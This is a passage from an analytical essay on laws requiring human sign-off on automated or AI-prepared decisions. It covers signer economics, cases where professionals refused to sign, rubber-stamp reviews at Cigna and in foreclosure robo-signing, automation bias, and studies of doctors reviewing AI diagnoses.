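Most of the evidence on patients' access to care favours repeal. Styrsky and colleagues cite a study of North Carolina after neighbouring Virginia let nurse practitioners work independently in 2018. Many went to work in Virginia, and the number of nurse practitioners per 100,000 residents fell by 20 per cent in North Carolina's interior counties. Another study they cite found that physicians' malpractice rates fell by 21 to 24 per cent where states relaxed the rules, with no increase in claims against nurses. If that is right, these agreements had exposed physicians to real legal risk, and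 part of the fee compensated them for it.

### How many signers the work needs

The number of people a sign-off rule employs follows from simple arithmetic:

signers = cases × share needing approval × minutes per approval ÷ minutes one signer works

A signer who works 1,700 hours a year has 102,000 minutes. One million renewals a year would then need the following numbers of physicians.

| What the rule requires | Full-time signers |
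|---|---|
| 15 minutes on every renewal | 147 |
| 1 minute on every renewal | 10 |
| 1 minute on a 5 per cent sample | 0.5 |

The law can look the same in the first two rows, since a physician approves every renewal in both. If reviews shrank from 15 minutes to one, the number of renewals would have to grow fifteenfold to keep all 147 physicians employed. If a regulator then required review of only a 5 per cent sample, as it might once a system had a good record, the number of renewals would have to reach 300 times the original volume.

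Pay can stay high even when far fewer people are employed. If ten physicians collected $2 for each of the million renewals, each would earn $200,000 a year. But about 137 others would be looking for work, and many of them would probably sign for less. To keep that pay, the ten would need some way to stop the others from competing, or there would have to be enough demand for physicians elsewhere.

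Longer reviews employ more people but cost more. At $2.47 a minute, a 15-minute review costs about $37, more than the $25 the example company earns on a renewal. The company would have to raise its price, shorten the review or get the rule changed.

Legislators could set the number of signers more directly by limiting how many cases each may approve. California did something similar when it limited each doctor to supervising four nurses, as The Economist reported in 2018. A limit of 10,000 AI-prepared renewals per physician per year would require 100 physicians for a million renewals, even if each review took only seconds. Such a limit would work like the two-pilot rule and share its weakness, since companies would be paying for people they could do without.

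### Why radiologists are still in demand

Radiology appears to contradict this arithmetic. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said people should stop training radiologists. AI tools for reading scans have since spread, but the average American radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025 and demand was growing, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. In November 2026, Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* reported that a shortage of radiologists was pushing hospitals to buy AI to increase capacity, not to replace radiologists.

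One possible reason is that a doctor must make the final diagnosis. A hospital that needs a physician to interpret each scan cannot dismiss its radiologists, however capable its software is. Payment may matter as much. The same market report, from a company that sells medical data, found that reimbursement determines which imaging tools become widely used.

But radiologists might have kept their jobs without such a rule, because many AI tools do not save them much time. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that software for detecting and prioritising problems can even slow radiologists down, because they have to work out which of its findings are false. With such tools, the minutes per case in the formula have stayed the same or risen.

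The number of cases also affects how many people are employed. The US population over 80 nearly tripled between 1980 and 2025, and older people use far more health care. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (O'Donnell and Jones, 2026) reports that the San Francisco Bay Area is short 600 imaging workers. These are technologists, who operate the scanners, not radiologists. A rule about who may interpret a scan can't explain a shortage of people to take one, so heavy demand for imaging probably contributes to the need for both kinds of worker.

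Growth in demand offsets automation only if the time saved on each case is fairly small. If the number of scans grew by 5 per cent a year and AI suddenly halved the time each one took, radiology would need about 14 years to employ as many people as before. Medical school places are growing slowly, so a shortage of radiologists could hide part of that loss, because hospitals would fill vacancies before they dismissed anyone.

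Radiology is weak evidence that a required signature protects jobs, because it mostly reflects a period when the software did only part of the work. A better test would compare places where software is legally allowed to report a scan on its own with places where it isn't, once the software is good enough for hospitals to want to use it that way.

### Licensed jobs and AI

If sign-off rules protect workers from AI, licensed jobs should be holding up better than unlicensed jobs that AI can do equally well. Researchers have not yet separated the two groups. The Census Bureau working paper *You're (not) Hired* (2026) finds that the industries most exposed to AI have hired fewer early-career workers since ChatGPT's release, but it sorts industries by exposure, not licensing. It also finds some signs that the trends began to shift earlier, around the start of the Covid pandemic.

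Licences protected workers in the last two recessions. Blair and Chung (2024), in *Licensure as a Credential*, compared licensed and unlicensed workers in the same industries, adjusting for differences in education and ability. Unemployment rose by 0.8 percentage points less for licensed workers in the Covid recession, and by 1.1 points less in the recession that began in 2007. The difference came from fewer layoffs rather than fewer resignations, and licensed workers did not accept lower pay in exchange.

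Employers who keep licensed workers through a recession avoid having to find new ones when business recovers. AI could permanently reduce the number of licensed workers they need, so employers may not have the same reason to keep them. If firms also hire fewer junior engineers or lawyers, fewer people will gain the experience needed to approve the work later. Signers could then become scarcer and more expensive, even as the total amount of work for people falls.

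## What happens when the people who must sign refuse?

The fee a signer can charge is one measure of their leverage, but leverage also depends on being able to refuse at any price. Over the past twenty years, American doctors, county clerks, judges and federal prosecutors have all refused. Most delayed the act in question by a few days or weeks. A few had a much longer effect, usually because a court or legislature then had to decide what to do.

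### The execution of Michael Morales

California planned to execute Michael Morales, whom a jury had convicted of rape and murder, on 21 February 2006. The state used three drugs in sequence: a barbiturate to make the prisoner unconscious, a paralytic, and a drug to stop the heart. If the barbiturate failed, the prisoner could be in agony and unable to show it. State records indicated that at least six men might have been conscious when they received the later drugs, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Twenty Years Since the Last Scheduled Execution in California*. The Los Angeles Times' *Change in Lethal Injections Ordered* reports that, a week before the date, Judge Jeremy Fogel let the state choose between using sedatives alone and having an anaesthesiologist make sure that Morales was unconscious before the other drugs went in.

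The state chose the anaesthesiologist. According to Human Rights Watch, officials first proposed that the warden of San Quentin prison do the monitoring, but the judge rejected this. They then found two anaesthesiologists willing to attend. Connecticut Public (2006) reported that both withdrew shortly before the execution, after an appeals court opinion suggested that they might have to step in personally if Morales woke up or showed pain. Stepping in would have meant helping to carry out an execution they had agreed to observe.

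Later that day Fogel allowed the state to proceed with a barbiturate alone, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Morales v. Hickman*. His order required a licensed medical professional to give the injection, which the state planned for that evening. San Quentin's spokesman announced that no such professional would come forward, and the state postponed the execution. Fogel then visited the execution chamber, held a four-day hearing and found in December 2006 that California's system was "broken, but it can be fixed". Prison Legal News' *California’s Lethal Injection Protocol Invalidated for Failure to Comply with APA* reports that a state court later struck down the replacement procedure because officials had adopted it without public notice and comment.

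California has not executed anyone since the two doctors withdrew. Their withdrawal is only part of the reason, because years of further litigation followed and the governor declared a moratorium in 2019. But the withdrawal gave the court time to examine a procedure the state had been about to use.

In Missouri, the effect of refusal depended heavily on the courts. A federal judge there also required an anaesthesiologist for executions in 2006, and the state wrote to nearly 300 without finding one who would agree. An appeals court removed the requirement in 2007, and Missouri resumed executions in 2009. The refusal was at least as complete as in California, but the state no longer needed an anaesthesiologist after the appeals court's ruling.

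### Marriage licences in Kentucky and Alabama

In June 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that same-sex couples have a constitutional right to marry. Kentucky's marriage licences carried the name of the county clerk who authorised them. Kim Davis, the elected clerk of Rowan County, objected on religious grounds to authorising same-sex marriages and stopped issuing licences to anyone. Couples could still get a licence in most neighbouring counties, but several sued for the right to get one in their own county.

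In August, a federal judge ordered Davis to resume issuing licences. She was elected, so no superior could dismiss her, and removing her would have required the state legislature to impeach her. When she continued to refuse, the judge jailed her for contempt on 3 September. Five of her six deputies agreed to issue licences and began the next day, about ten weeks after the refusal started. Davis left jail after five days and did not stop them.

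Davis failed to stop couples from marrying in Rowan County, but her refusal led to a change in the licence form. Her jailing had made national news, and a newly elected governor, Matt Bevin, ordered clerks' names off the licences that December. The legislature wrote the change into law in 2016. The change came too late to protect Davis from liability. In 2023 a jury ordered her to pay $100,000 to one couple she had turned away, and the Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal in November 2025.

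Alabama law provided that probate judges "may" issue marriage licences, so several stopped issuing them altogether. For about four years, couples in those counties had to go elsewhere. The legislature ended the dispute in 2019 by abolishing the licence. Couples now fill in a form and swear before a notary that they are eligible to marry. The probate judge must record the form, and the couple no longer needs the judge's permission.

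Alabama's marriage licence was easy to give up because the official mostly checked facts that the couple could themselves swear to. A legislature would find it harder to replace a surgeon's judgement with a form. But if AI did the checking reliably and the human only signed, more professional approvals would become easier to give up.

### The case against Eric Adams

On 10 February 2025 Emil Bove, the acting second-in-command of the US Justice Department, ordered prosecutors in Manhattan to drop corruption charges against New York's mayor, Eric Adams. A government lawyer had to sign the motion, and a judge had to approve it. Danielle Sassoon, the acting US attorney in Manhattan, refused in a letter to the attorney general, which Congress has published as *Resignation Letter of Danielle Sassoon* (2025). She was "confident" that Adams, who denied the charges, had committed the crimes, according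 to the Associated Press article *Federal prosecutor resigns after refusing DOJ order to drop NYC Mayor Adams*.

Bove accepted Sassoon's resignation the next day. In the *Letter from Acting Deputy Attorney General Emil Bove III to U.S. Attorney* (2025), he accused her of pursuing a "politically motivated prosecution" against an express instruction. The department's headquarters took over the case. Seven prosecutors resigned over the order, according to the Wikipedia article *2025 U.S. Department of Justice resignations*. One of them, Hagan Scotten, wrote in a letter published by the American Presidency Project that nobody had asked him to file the motion, but he entirely agreed with Sassoon's refusal.

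The department had thousands of lawyers and needed only one who was willing to sign. Lawyers in Washington signed and filed the motion on 14 February, four days after Bove's order.

Sassoon had expected the judge, Dale Ho, to reject such a motion as improper, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Order to Drop Adams Case Fuels Resignations in DC, NYC*. Ho did dismiss the case in April, but he barred the department from charging Adams again, an option it had wanted to keep. He did so partly because the threat of new charges could make the mayor seem beholden to the federal government. By then the prosecutors' letters had made their objections known to the judge and the public. The refusals did not save the prosecution, but they probably made it harder for the government to keep the option of new charges.

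### The Comey and James indictments

The government had more trouble finding a lawful substitute in Virginia. Erik Siebert, the US attorney there, had reportedly told senior officials that he doubted the cases against James Comey, a former FBI director, and Letitia James, New York's attorney general. Siebert resigned on 19 September 2025, hours after President Trump said he wanted him out. Three days later Attorney General Pam Bondi appointed Lindsey Halligan, a former White House aide who had never worked as a prosecutor. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Opinion and Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Indictment* (2025) records that Halligan presented the Comey case to the grand jury alone and was the only prosecutor to sign the indictment. The grand jury indicted Comey on 25 September, five days before the legal deadline for charging him. Two weeks later Halligan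 obtained the James indictment, also alone.

Federal law lets the attorney general appoint an interim US attorney for 120 days. If that term expires, the district's judges may appoint someone until the Senate confirms a permanent one. Siebert had served his 120 days, and the judges had then reappointed him. Judge Cameron McGowan Currie concluded that only the district's judges could choose his successor, and dismissed both indictments on 24 November 2025.

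Bondi had tried to fix the problem by approving Halligan's signatures afterwards. She stated in an order of 31 October that she had reviewed the grand jury proceedings, although the government did not yet have a complete transcript. Currie rejected this fix, writing that if it worked, the government could send "any private citizen off the street" to obtain an indictment and then approve it later (quoted in Reason, 2025).

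An invalid signature does not always lead to dismissal. In New Jersey, a trial court disregarded an unlawfully serving US attorney's signature on an indictment because she had played no part in the investigation or the grand jury proceedings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Court Says Interim U.S. Attorney was Unlawfully Appointed* (2025). Courts in Nevada and California also removed improperly appointed prosecutors from cases without dismissing the charges. In Virginia, career prosecutors appear to have stayed out of the grand jury room. If one of them had presented the evidence alongside Halligan, the indictments might well have survived despite her invalid signature.

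The government appealed. On 15 September 2026, a Justice Department lawyer told the Fourth Circuit that a mere "error in the title" did not justify dismissal (Naham, 2026, *Appeals court mentions Judge Cannon as Trump DOJ tries to revive Comey*). Comey and James argued that the government's reading would let a president keep loyal interim prosecutors in place indefinitely without the Senate's consent (Goudsward, 2026, *US appeals court to hear DOJ bid to revive cases against Trump*). Two of the three judges seemed to agree that the improper appointment doomed the cases, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Appears Split On Reviving Comey, James Indictments*.

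The original dismissals left the government free to try again. It put the James case to two more grand juries in December 2025, and both declined to indict her. Currie suggested that the deadline for refiling the Comey charges had passed, the ABA Journal reported. Prosecutors have since charged Comey over a social media post that they describe as a threat to Trump and, in October 2026, over an alleged 2016 leak. They filed the leak charge without a grand jury. Goldsmith (2026), in *DOJ’s Third Effort to Get Comey Is Another Loser*, argues that the law required a grand jury indictment within ten years, so the government has missed this deadline too. The outcome is uncertain, though, since the judge questioned Comey's request for dismissal at a hearing on 30 October, according to Deese (2026), in *Judge grills Comey lawyers on dismissal bid*.

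### Why some refusals held

| Case | Was there a substitute? | How long the refusal held | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morales | No licensed professional would come forward | Past the execution date | The court reviewed the whole procedure |
| Rowan County | Deputies, and clerks in other counties | About ten weeks | The judge jailed the clerk, and the state later changed the form |
| Alabama | Judges in other counties | About four years in some counties | The legislature abolished the licence |
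| Adams | Any willing department lawyer | Four days | Others filed the motion, and the judge changed its terms |
| Comey and James | A new appointee, whom the court found unlawful | Six days from Siebert's resignation to the first indictment | The court dismissed both indictments |

The length of the delay depends mostly on whether a substitute is available, which also limits what a signer can charge. Doctors have made substitutes scarcer by acting together. In 2010 the American Board of Anesthesiology decided to revoke the certification of members who take part in executions, so a doctor who steps in for a colleague now risks their career. Federal prosecutors have no similar rule against replacing a colleague who resigns on principle.

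It also matters whether those seeking the signature can dismiss the person who refuses. Davis, an elected official, held out for weeks, while Sassoon was out of office within a day. Siebert was appointed by a court, and whether a president can fire such a prosecutor is unsettled. Seidel reports in *Federal appeals panel considers who can fire top federal prosecutors named* that a federal judge ruled in October 2026 that the president cannot do so unilaterally, and that an appeals court has heard the government's challenge. If the ruling stands, a prosecutor in Siebert's position could refuse to sign and remain in office.

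Publicity did little to stop the government from finding another signer. It mattered more when someone else still had a decision to make, as Judge Ho did in the Adams case and Kentucky's governor did over the form.

The government can also try to widen the pool of lawful signers. Congress could allow repeated 120-day appointments with a short amendment, if it could agree on one. The courts may widen the pool instead. In August 2026 an appeals court held that the chief federal prosecutor in northern New York was serving unlawfully when he subpoenaed James's office, according to CBS News' *Appeals court says federal prosecutor who subpoenaed Letitia James was unlawfully appointed* (2026). The government has asked the Supreme Court to review that decision. One question in the *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* by Sauer, Duva and colleagues is whether someone who does not qualify as the acting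 US attorney may still receive most of the job's duties by delegation. If the Court says yes, the government could replace a reluctant prosecutor much more easily.

AI could make that replacement more effective. Halligan had no prosecutorial experience and apparently presented the case to the grand jury without help from career prosecutors. A future appointee could have software that searches the evidence, drafts the charges and prepares the presentation. The government would then need only one lawful signer to cooperate instead of a team, and the rules on who may sign would matter more than they do now. Fewer people involved in the case would also mean fewer who could resign and explain why.

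### Whose leverage is it?

Most citizens cannot stop an execution or a prosecution by withholding a signature. The best argument that professionals' power to refuse still serves them is that professionals can see abuses that outsiders cannot, and can refuse when it matters. Citizens who knew nothing about the Adams evidence learned from the prosecutors' letters that the people closest to the case objected. Sassoon and the others gave up their jobs, so it is hard to explain their refusal as a bid for money. Everyone who might become a target is safer when the government must persuade several independent professionals before it can prosecute someone.

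But officials can also use this power against citizens. Davis, too, acted on conscience and accepted the personal consequences, and she used her office to deny couples a right that the Supreme Court had just recognised. Someone who admires Sassoon and deplores Davis, or the reverse, needs a reason beyond the sincerity of the refusal. One relevant difference is that Sassoon resigned and left the decision to others, while Davis kept her office and defied a court order. But that distinction favours resignation, which is the easiest kind of refusal to get around because someone else can then sign.

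The democratic objection applies even when the professional is right about the case. Mark Freeman, arguing for the Justice Department in the dispute over firing US attorneys, said of prosecutors' power that "it is essential that the president be the one who can be blamed". Voters can remove a president for dropping a good case or bringing a bad one, but they cannot remove an anaesthesiologist or a career prosecutor. Donald Verrilli, on the other side, replied that Congress wanted Senate-confirmed prosecutors and that the administration was evading that check. Both lawyers appeal to elected government but disagree over whether the president alone should represent it.

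Professions can also use their leverage for their own benefit. In July 1962 most doctors in the Canadian province of Saskatchewan closed their practices when the government introduced public medical insurance. The government flew in doctors from Britain and elsewhere, and the two sides settled after 23 days. The insurance survived, but the doctors continued to be paid a fee for each service and won the right to practise outside the plan. Some American physicians use their leverage less visibly by charging nurse practitioners for legally required collaborative agreements, and patients have no say in the price.

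This problem gets worse when signers organise. A lone objector is easy to replace, so refusal is strongest when a whole profession acts together, and professions unite most easily when their own income or independence is at stake. A profession may still defend the public by refusing, as anaesthesiologists arguably do by staying out of executions. But the public cannot instruct it to, and can do little if it bargains for higher fees instead.

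Grand juries give ordinary citizens a similar veto. Federal prosecutors generally need votes from at least 12 grand jurors, drawn by the court from the local population, to obtain a felony indictment. Comey's grand jury rejected one of the three counts Halligan first presented, and the two later grand juries in the James case rejected all the charges. Nobody could fire those jurors or hire friendlier ones, though prosecutors could try again with another panel. Grand jurors usually hear only the prosecution's side and rarely refuse to indict. Still, the law reserves this decision for them even though they need no licence and have no fee to protect.

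## Do the people who sign check the machine's work, and does it help?

A signer has to notice that a case is bad before refusing it. The anaesthesiologists and prosecutors who refused had each thought hard about a single prisoner or defendant. But most required approvals are routine, and signers may have only seconds for each. Experiments suggest that even reviewers who take their time miss many of a machine's mistakes and sometimes add their own.

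### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported, citing internal records, that doctors at Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they denied through a system called PxDx. They denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022. The software compared the procedure on each bill with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. When the two didn't match, it sent the claim to a doctor, who signed denials in batches without opening the patient's file. A former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

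At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take about 100 hours of doctors' time. At 15 minutes each, they would have kept about 265 doctors busy full time for the two months. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in that period. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that manual review would have meant hiring many more medical directors, and that the system had "undoubtedly saved billions of dollars".

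Cigna estimated that only 5 per cent of patients would appeal, so appeals were likely to correct few of the errors. One patient who appealed was Nick van Terheyden, a physician. Cigna had refused to pay for his $350 vitamin D test, and its second reviewer upheld the refusal. An outside doctor overturned it seven months after the test.

Cigna replied that the reporting had mischaracterised a simple process for paying doctors faster. It said PxDx covered only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, paid 94 per cent of the claims it handled automatically, and was used only after treatment. A doctor whose claim was denied could resubmit it with an updated diagnosis code. The software, Cigna added, only matched codes and involved no AI. This suggests that many of the denials did limited harm. But Cigna also said that its medical directors reviewed the claims whose codes didn't match, which is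 hard to reconcile with an average of 1.2 seconds per claim.

ProPublica reported that Congress opened an inquiry. Patients sued in California and Connecticut. In the California case, the insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether treatment was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors operated the system. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The judge found that the plans did not allow an algorithm to make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the ...". At that stage he had to assume that most of what the patients alleged was true. He also dismissed some of their claims and found that three of the plaintiffs had never gone through PxDx review. The case was still pending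 in August 2026, with a trial set for November 2027, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

### Robo-signing

American banks had done something similar with foreclosures. In 23 states and other jurisdictions, a lender must go to court to repossess a home, and it usually files an affidavit about the debt. The signer swears to have personal knowledge of the facts. Judges routinely decided these cases from the documents, without a trial, so they depended on the signer having checked the facts.

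The head of Ally Financial's foreclosure team testified to signing 400 affidavits a day and up to 10,000 a month without checking the supporting documents, according to *Ally Financial, Incorporated Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012) by the Office of Inspector General at HUD, the federal housing department. At 400 a day, a person who did nothing else for eight hours would have had 72 seconds for each affidavit.

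The HUD Office of Inspector General's *A Summary of the Foreclosure and Claims Process Reviews* (2012) covers five large mortgage companies, including Ally. It found that most signers at Wells Fargo checked only that their own name was typed correctly. Wells Fargo and Chase gave employees titles such as vice president just so they could sign. Notaries, whose job was to witness the signatures, often stamped the documents without seeing anyone sign. Over two years, the five companies used these processes in 34,357 claims on federal mortgage insurance and received more than $4.1 billion.

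Ally called the problem a "procedural error" and said in October 2010 that it had found no inappropriate foreclosures. Most borrowers may well have been behind on their payments. But at Bank of America and Chase, inspectors found some debts unsupported or added up wrongly, which is the kind of mistake a real review should catch.

In February 2012 the five companies agreed to a $25 billion settlement, most of it relief for borrowers. HUD's *Federal Government and State Attorneys General Reach $25 Billion Agreement* (2012) shows that the deal also covered other abuses, such as deceptive offers to modify loans, so not all of the money was a penalty for robo-signing. The companies had to make sure signers reviewed the evidence, and a monitor could impose penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

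Both cases show that a company can meet a demand for human approval with hardly any human work. They can't show how common rubber-stamping is, because neither involved modern AI and both came to light as scandals. In both, the signers worked for the company that wanted the signature. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had cleared, which gave them little reason to slow down.

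### Why people miss a machine's mistakes

Giving reviewers more time would not solve the whole problem, because people tend to follow a machine's suggestion even when available evidence shows it is wrong. This tendency, called automation bias, might lead a doctor to prescribe a drug the software recommends despite an allergy recorded in the patient's notes. It can also lead people to miss a problem because the software raised no alert. For example, a doctor who relies on automatic allergy warnings may stop reading the notes.

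Checking gets harder as the machine improves. Suppose software makes a mistake in one of every 500 prescription renewals, and a physician reviews 400 a day. The physician will see about four mistakes in a five-day week, among 2,000 renewals that look much the same. A physician who approves everything without reading it will be right 99.8 per cent of the time. An employer who looks only at how often physicians agree with the software can't tell which ones are careful.

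Review also becomes expensive per mistake prevented. At the $2.47 a minute that a general practitioner earned in the earlier example, one-minute reviews would cost about $1,235 for every mistake that appeared on the physician's screen. If the physician caught half of them, each catch would cost about $2,470. That may be worth paying to prevent a fatal overdose, but far too much to keep a refill from running out a day early.

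### Green's review of 41 policies

The best-known critique of human oversight rules, Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, as the European Union's data protection law does. Fourteen stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement.

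Green's main finding is that people are generally bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong, so the evidence does not support the assumption behind these policies. Police in London who used live facial recognition believed its matches about three times as often as the matches were correct. American judges made the opposite mistake and often overrode recommendations, based on risk scores, to release defendants before trial. This raised detention rates, and judges tended to be harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score.

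The usual remedies didn't work well either. Training reduced automation bias but didn't eliminate it. Explanations of an algorithm's reasoning sometimes made people trust it more even when it was wrong. Judging an algorithm's prediction can also be harder than making one. Green points out that agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than staff, and then ask the same staff to catch the algorithms' errors.

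Green also finds that oversight rules make bad algorithms easier to adopt. An agency can avoid the question of whether an algorithm is good enough to use by telling critics that a person makes the final decision. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld one sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score, but Green notes that a score can't improve sentencing if it never changes the sentence a judge imposes.

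Green proposes "institutional oversight" instead of case-by-case checking. An agency would have to justify its use of an algorithm in writing and show evidence that any human review it plans works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval.

This would probably do more than a signature to stop a bad system from being adopted, but it would miss individual mistakes once the system was running. It would also move power from the many people who approve cases to the few who approve systems. A physician who signs each renewal can refuse to sign on any day, while a public body that approves the software has leverage mainly at the start. Green's aim is to protect the people the decisions affect, so the signers' loss of leverage isn't an objection on his terms.

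Much of Green's evidence concerns crude risk scores and facial recognition systems that were often wrong. Today's AI makes fewer mistakes in many tasks, so adopting bad tools is less of a concern, but it is harder to be confident that people can supervise good ones.

### Trials with doctors

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023, before chatbots were common at work. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but slightly worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were more accurate than the AI, but adding a person tended to lower performance when the AI was more accurate.

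Language models have made that second situation more common in medicine. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American physicians difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent, against 74 per cent for those with only their usual resources. The physicians who had GPT-4 gained little from it, even though it scored about 16 percentage points higher on its own than the group without it.

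Changing how clinicians and AI work together can help. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 70 clinicians used a chatbot that compared its assessment with theirs and set out where they disagreed. Their accuracy was 85 per cent when they saw the AI's assessment first, 82 per cent when they gave their own first, and 75 per cent with conventional resources. But the AI alone did at least as well as either group using it, so the trial is stronger evidence that AI can improve doctors' accuracy than that doctors improve the AI's.

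These results don't show what happens when the AI makes a mistake the doctor could catch, so researchers test this by planting errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases with advice from a chatbot. For half of the physicians, the advice on three cases contained deliberate mistakes. That group scored 73 per cent overall, compared with 85 per cent for the group with sound advice. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, the bad advice lowered scores on them by more than 20 percentage points. All the physicians had just completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically.

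Experience gives reviewers some protection against a machine's errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience were correct about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20 per cent of the time and the most experienced 46 per cent. Even the most experienced therefore accepted many errors they would probably have avoided reading the scans alone.

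Brodeur and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1-preview model on real emergency cases from a Boston hospital, in a paper that first circulated as *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024) and came out in Science in April 2026. The model and two doctors worked from the written records of 76 patients at three stages of care, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *AI Outperformed Doctors at Diagnosing Real-World ER Patients in a New Study*. Two other doctors graded the answers without knowing which came from the model, according to *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians* (Angelo, 2026). The study did not ask any of the doctors to supervise the model.

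At triage, when the least information was available about the patient, the model gave the right diagnosis or one very close to it in about 67 per cent of cases, compared with about 55 and 50 per cent for the two doctors, according to Hoodline's *Boston's New AI Hotshot Out-Triages ER Docs, Study Finds* (2026). The model was right or very close for about nine more patients than the better doctor, and the gap narrowed as more information came in.

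The comparison is limited because both doctors were specialists in internal medicine, not emergency medicine, and neither could see or question the patient. But o1-preview dates from 2024 and is well behind current models. If a hospital asked these two doctors to approve o1-preview's triage diagnoses from the same records, they would be checking diagnoses more accurate than their own.

### How a reviewer can lower accuracy

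A reviewer who is less accurate than the machine can catch some of its errors, but will also object to many correct answers. Suppose an AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and a reviewer working alone would be right in 800. If their mistakes are unrelated, the cases divide as follows.

| | Reviewer would be right | Reviewer would be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | 720 | 180 |
| **AI is wrong** | 80 | 20 |

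A reviewer who approves everything leaves accuracy at 90 per cent. One who always substitutes their own answer fixes 80 errors but spoils 180 correct answers, so accuracy falls to 80 per cent. One who overrides the AI only on strong evidence might fix 40 errors and spoil 10 correct answers, which would raise accuracy to 93 per cent. The reviewer's own overall accuracy is the same in all three cases, so the result depends on whether they can tell their good objections from their bad ones.

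It gets harder for a reviewer to do more good than harm as the AI improves. If the AI were right in 990 cases, the same reviewer could fix at most 8 errors but spoil up to 198 correct answers. To fix more answers than they spoiled, they would have to be about 25 times as likely to act on a good objection as on a bad one, compared with just over twice as likely with the weaker AI.

These sums weaken a signer's position in an argument with an employer. A company with good data could show that most of its physicians' overrides were mistakes and tell them to override less. The company might be right, and patients might benefit. But physicians who know that every refusal will count against them will also hesitate when they should refuse. And a profession that can no longer show that its review makes people safer will find it harder to defend the rule requiring that review.

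### When a reviewer adds something

A reviewer helps most when they have information the machine lacks. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score when deciding which families to investigate, and an evaluation that Green cites found that they overrode many of the score's errors. A physician who meets a patient may notice that they are slurring their words or seem afraid of the relative who brought them in. This advantage mostly disappears when a physician in another city approves a finished order on a screen. It may also shrink as AI systems get access to video and fuller records.

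Reviewers may also do better if they form their own view before seeing the machine's. Green calls this approach promising, although in the trial by Everett and colleagues it made little difference whether the clinician or the AI went first. This kind of review also takes the most work, since the doctor has to do the whole diagnosis independently.

A second opinion is also more useful when its errors differ from those in the first. If the reviewer in the example made all of the AI's mistakes plus another 100, the reviewer couldn't correct any of the AI's mistakes. Doctors and language models may make some of the same mistakes because the models learned from what doctors wrote. A company could also get a second opinion from a different AI model. If that model's errors differ enough from the first one's, it could do part of the reviewer's job for a fraction of the price. A human reviewer would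 then have to catch what both models missed.

Average accuracy is also an incomplete measure, because some mistakes are much worse than others. A reviewer who turns ten trivial decisions from right to wrong but prevents one death does a great deal of good while lowering average accuracy. The trials mostly score every diagnosis alike and include too few cases to measure rare disasters. They also don't test whether a reviewer would refuse to help with something wrong. The prosecutors who refused to drop the Adams case objected to the purpose of the order, so their refusal would still have been needed if the legal analysis had been more accurate.

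### Loss of skill

All of these benefits depend on reviewers who could do the work themselves. The clearest warning so far that using AI may weaken this ability comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel that may become cancerous. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before and 22.4 per cent after, a fall of about a fifth.

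The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time, such as the mix of patients or the doctors' workload. Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill that takes years to learn. The doctors may instead have become less attentive when the highlighting was off, and a period of working without it might fix that. Lost skill and reduced attention would both weaken a rule that relies on the doctor to notice what the AI has missed.

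In the earlier example, a reviewer whose own accuracy fell from 80 to 70 per cent could fix at most 70 of the AI's errors instead of 80, and could spoil 270 correct answers instead of 180. Employers could slow the decline by having reviewers do some cases without AI, though they would work more slowly and perhaps less accurately on those cases. The remedy for newcomers is less clear. The Polish doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, most of them presumably without AI. Someone who trains with the highlighting always on may never acquire the skill that these doctors seem to have been losing.

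## Can the law require a real review instead of a signature?

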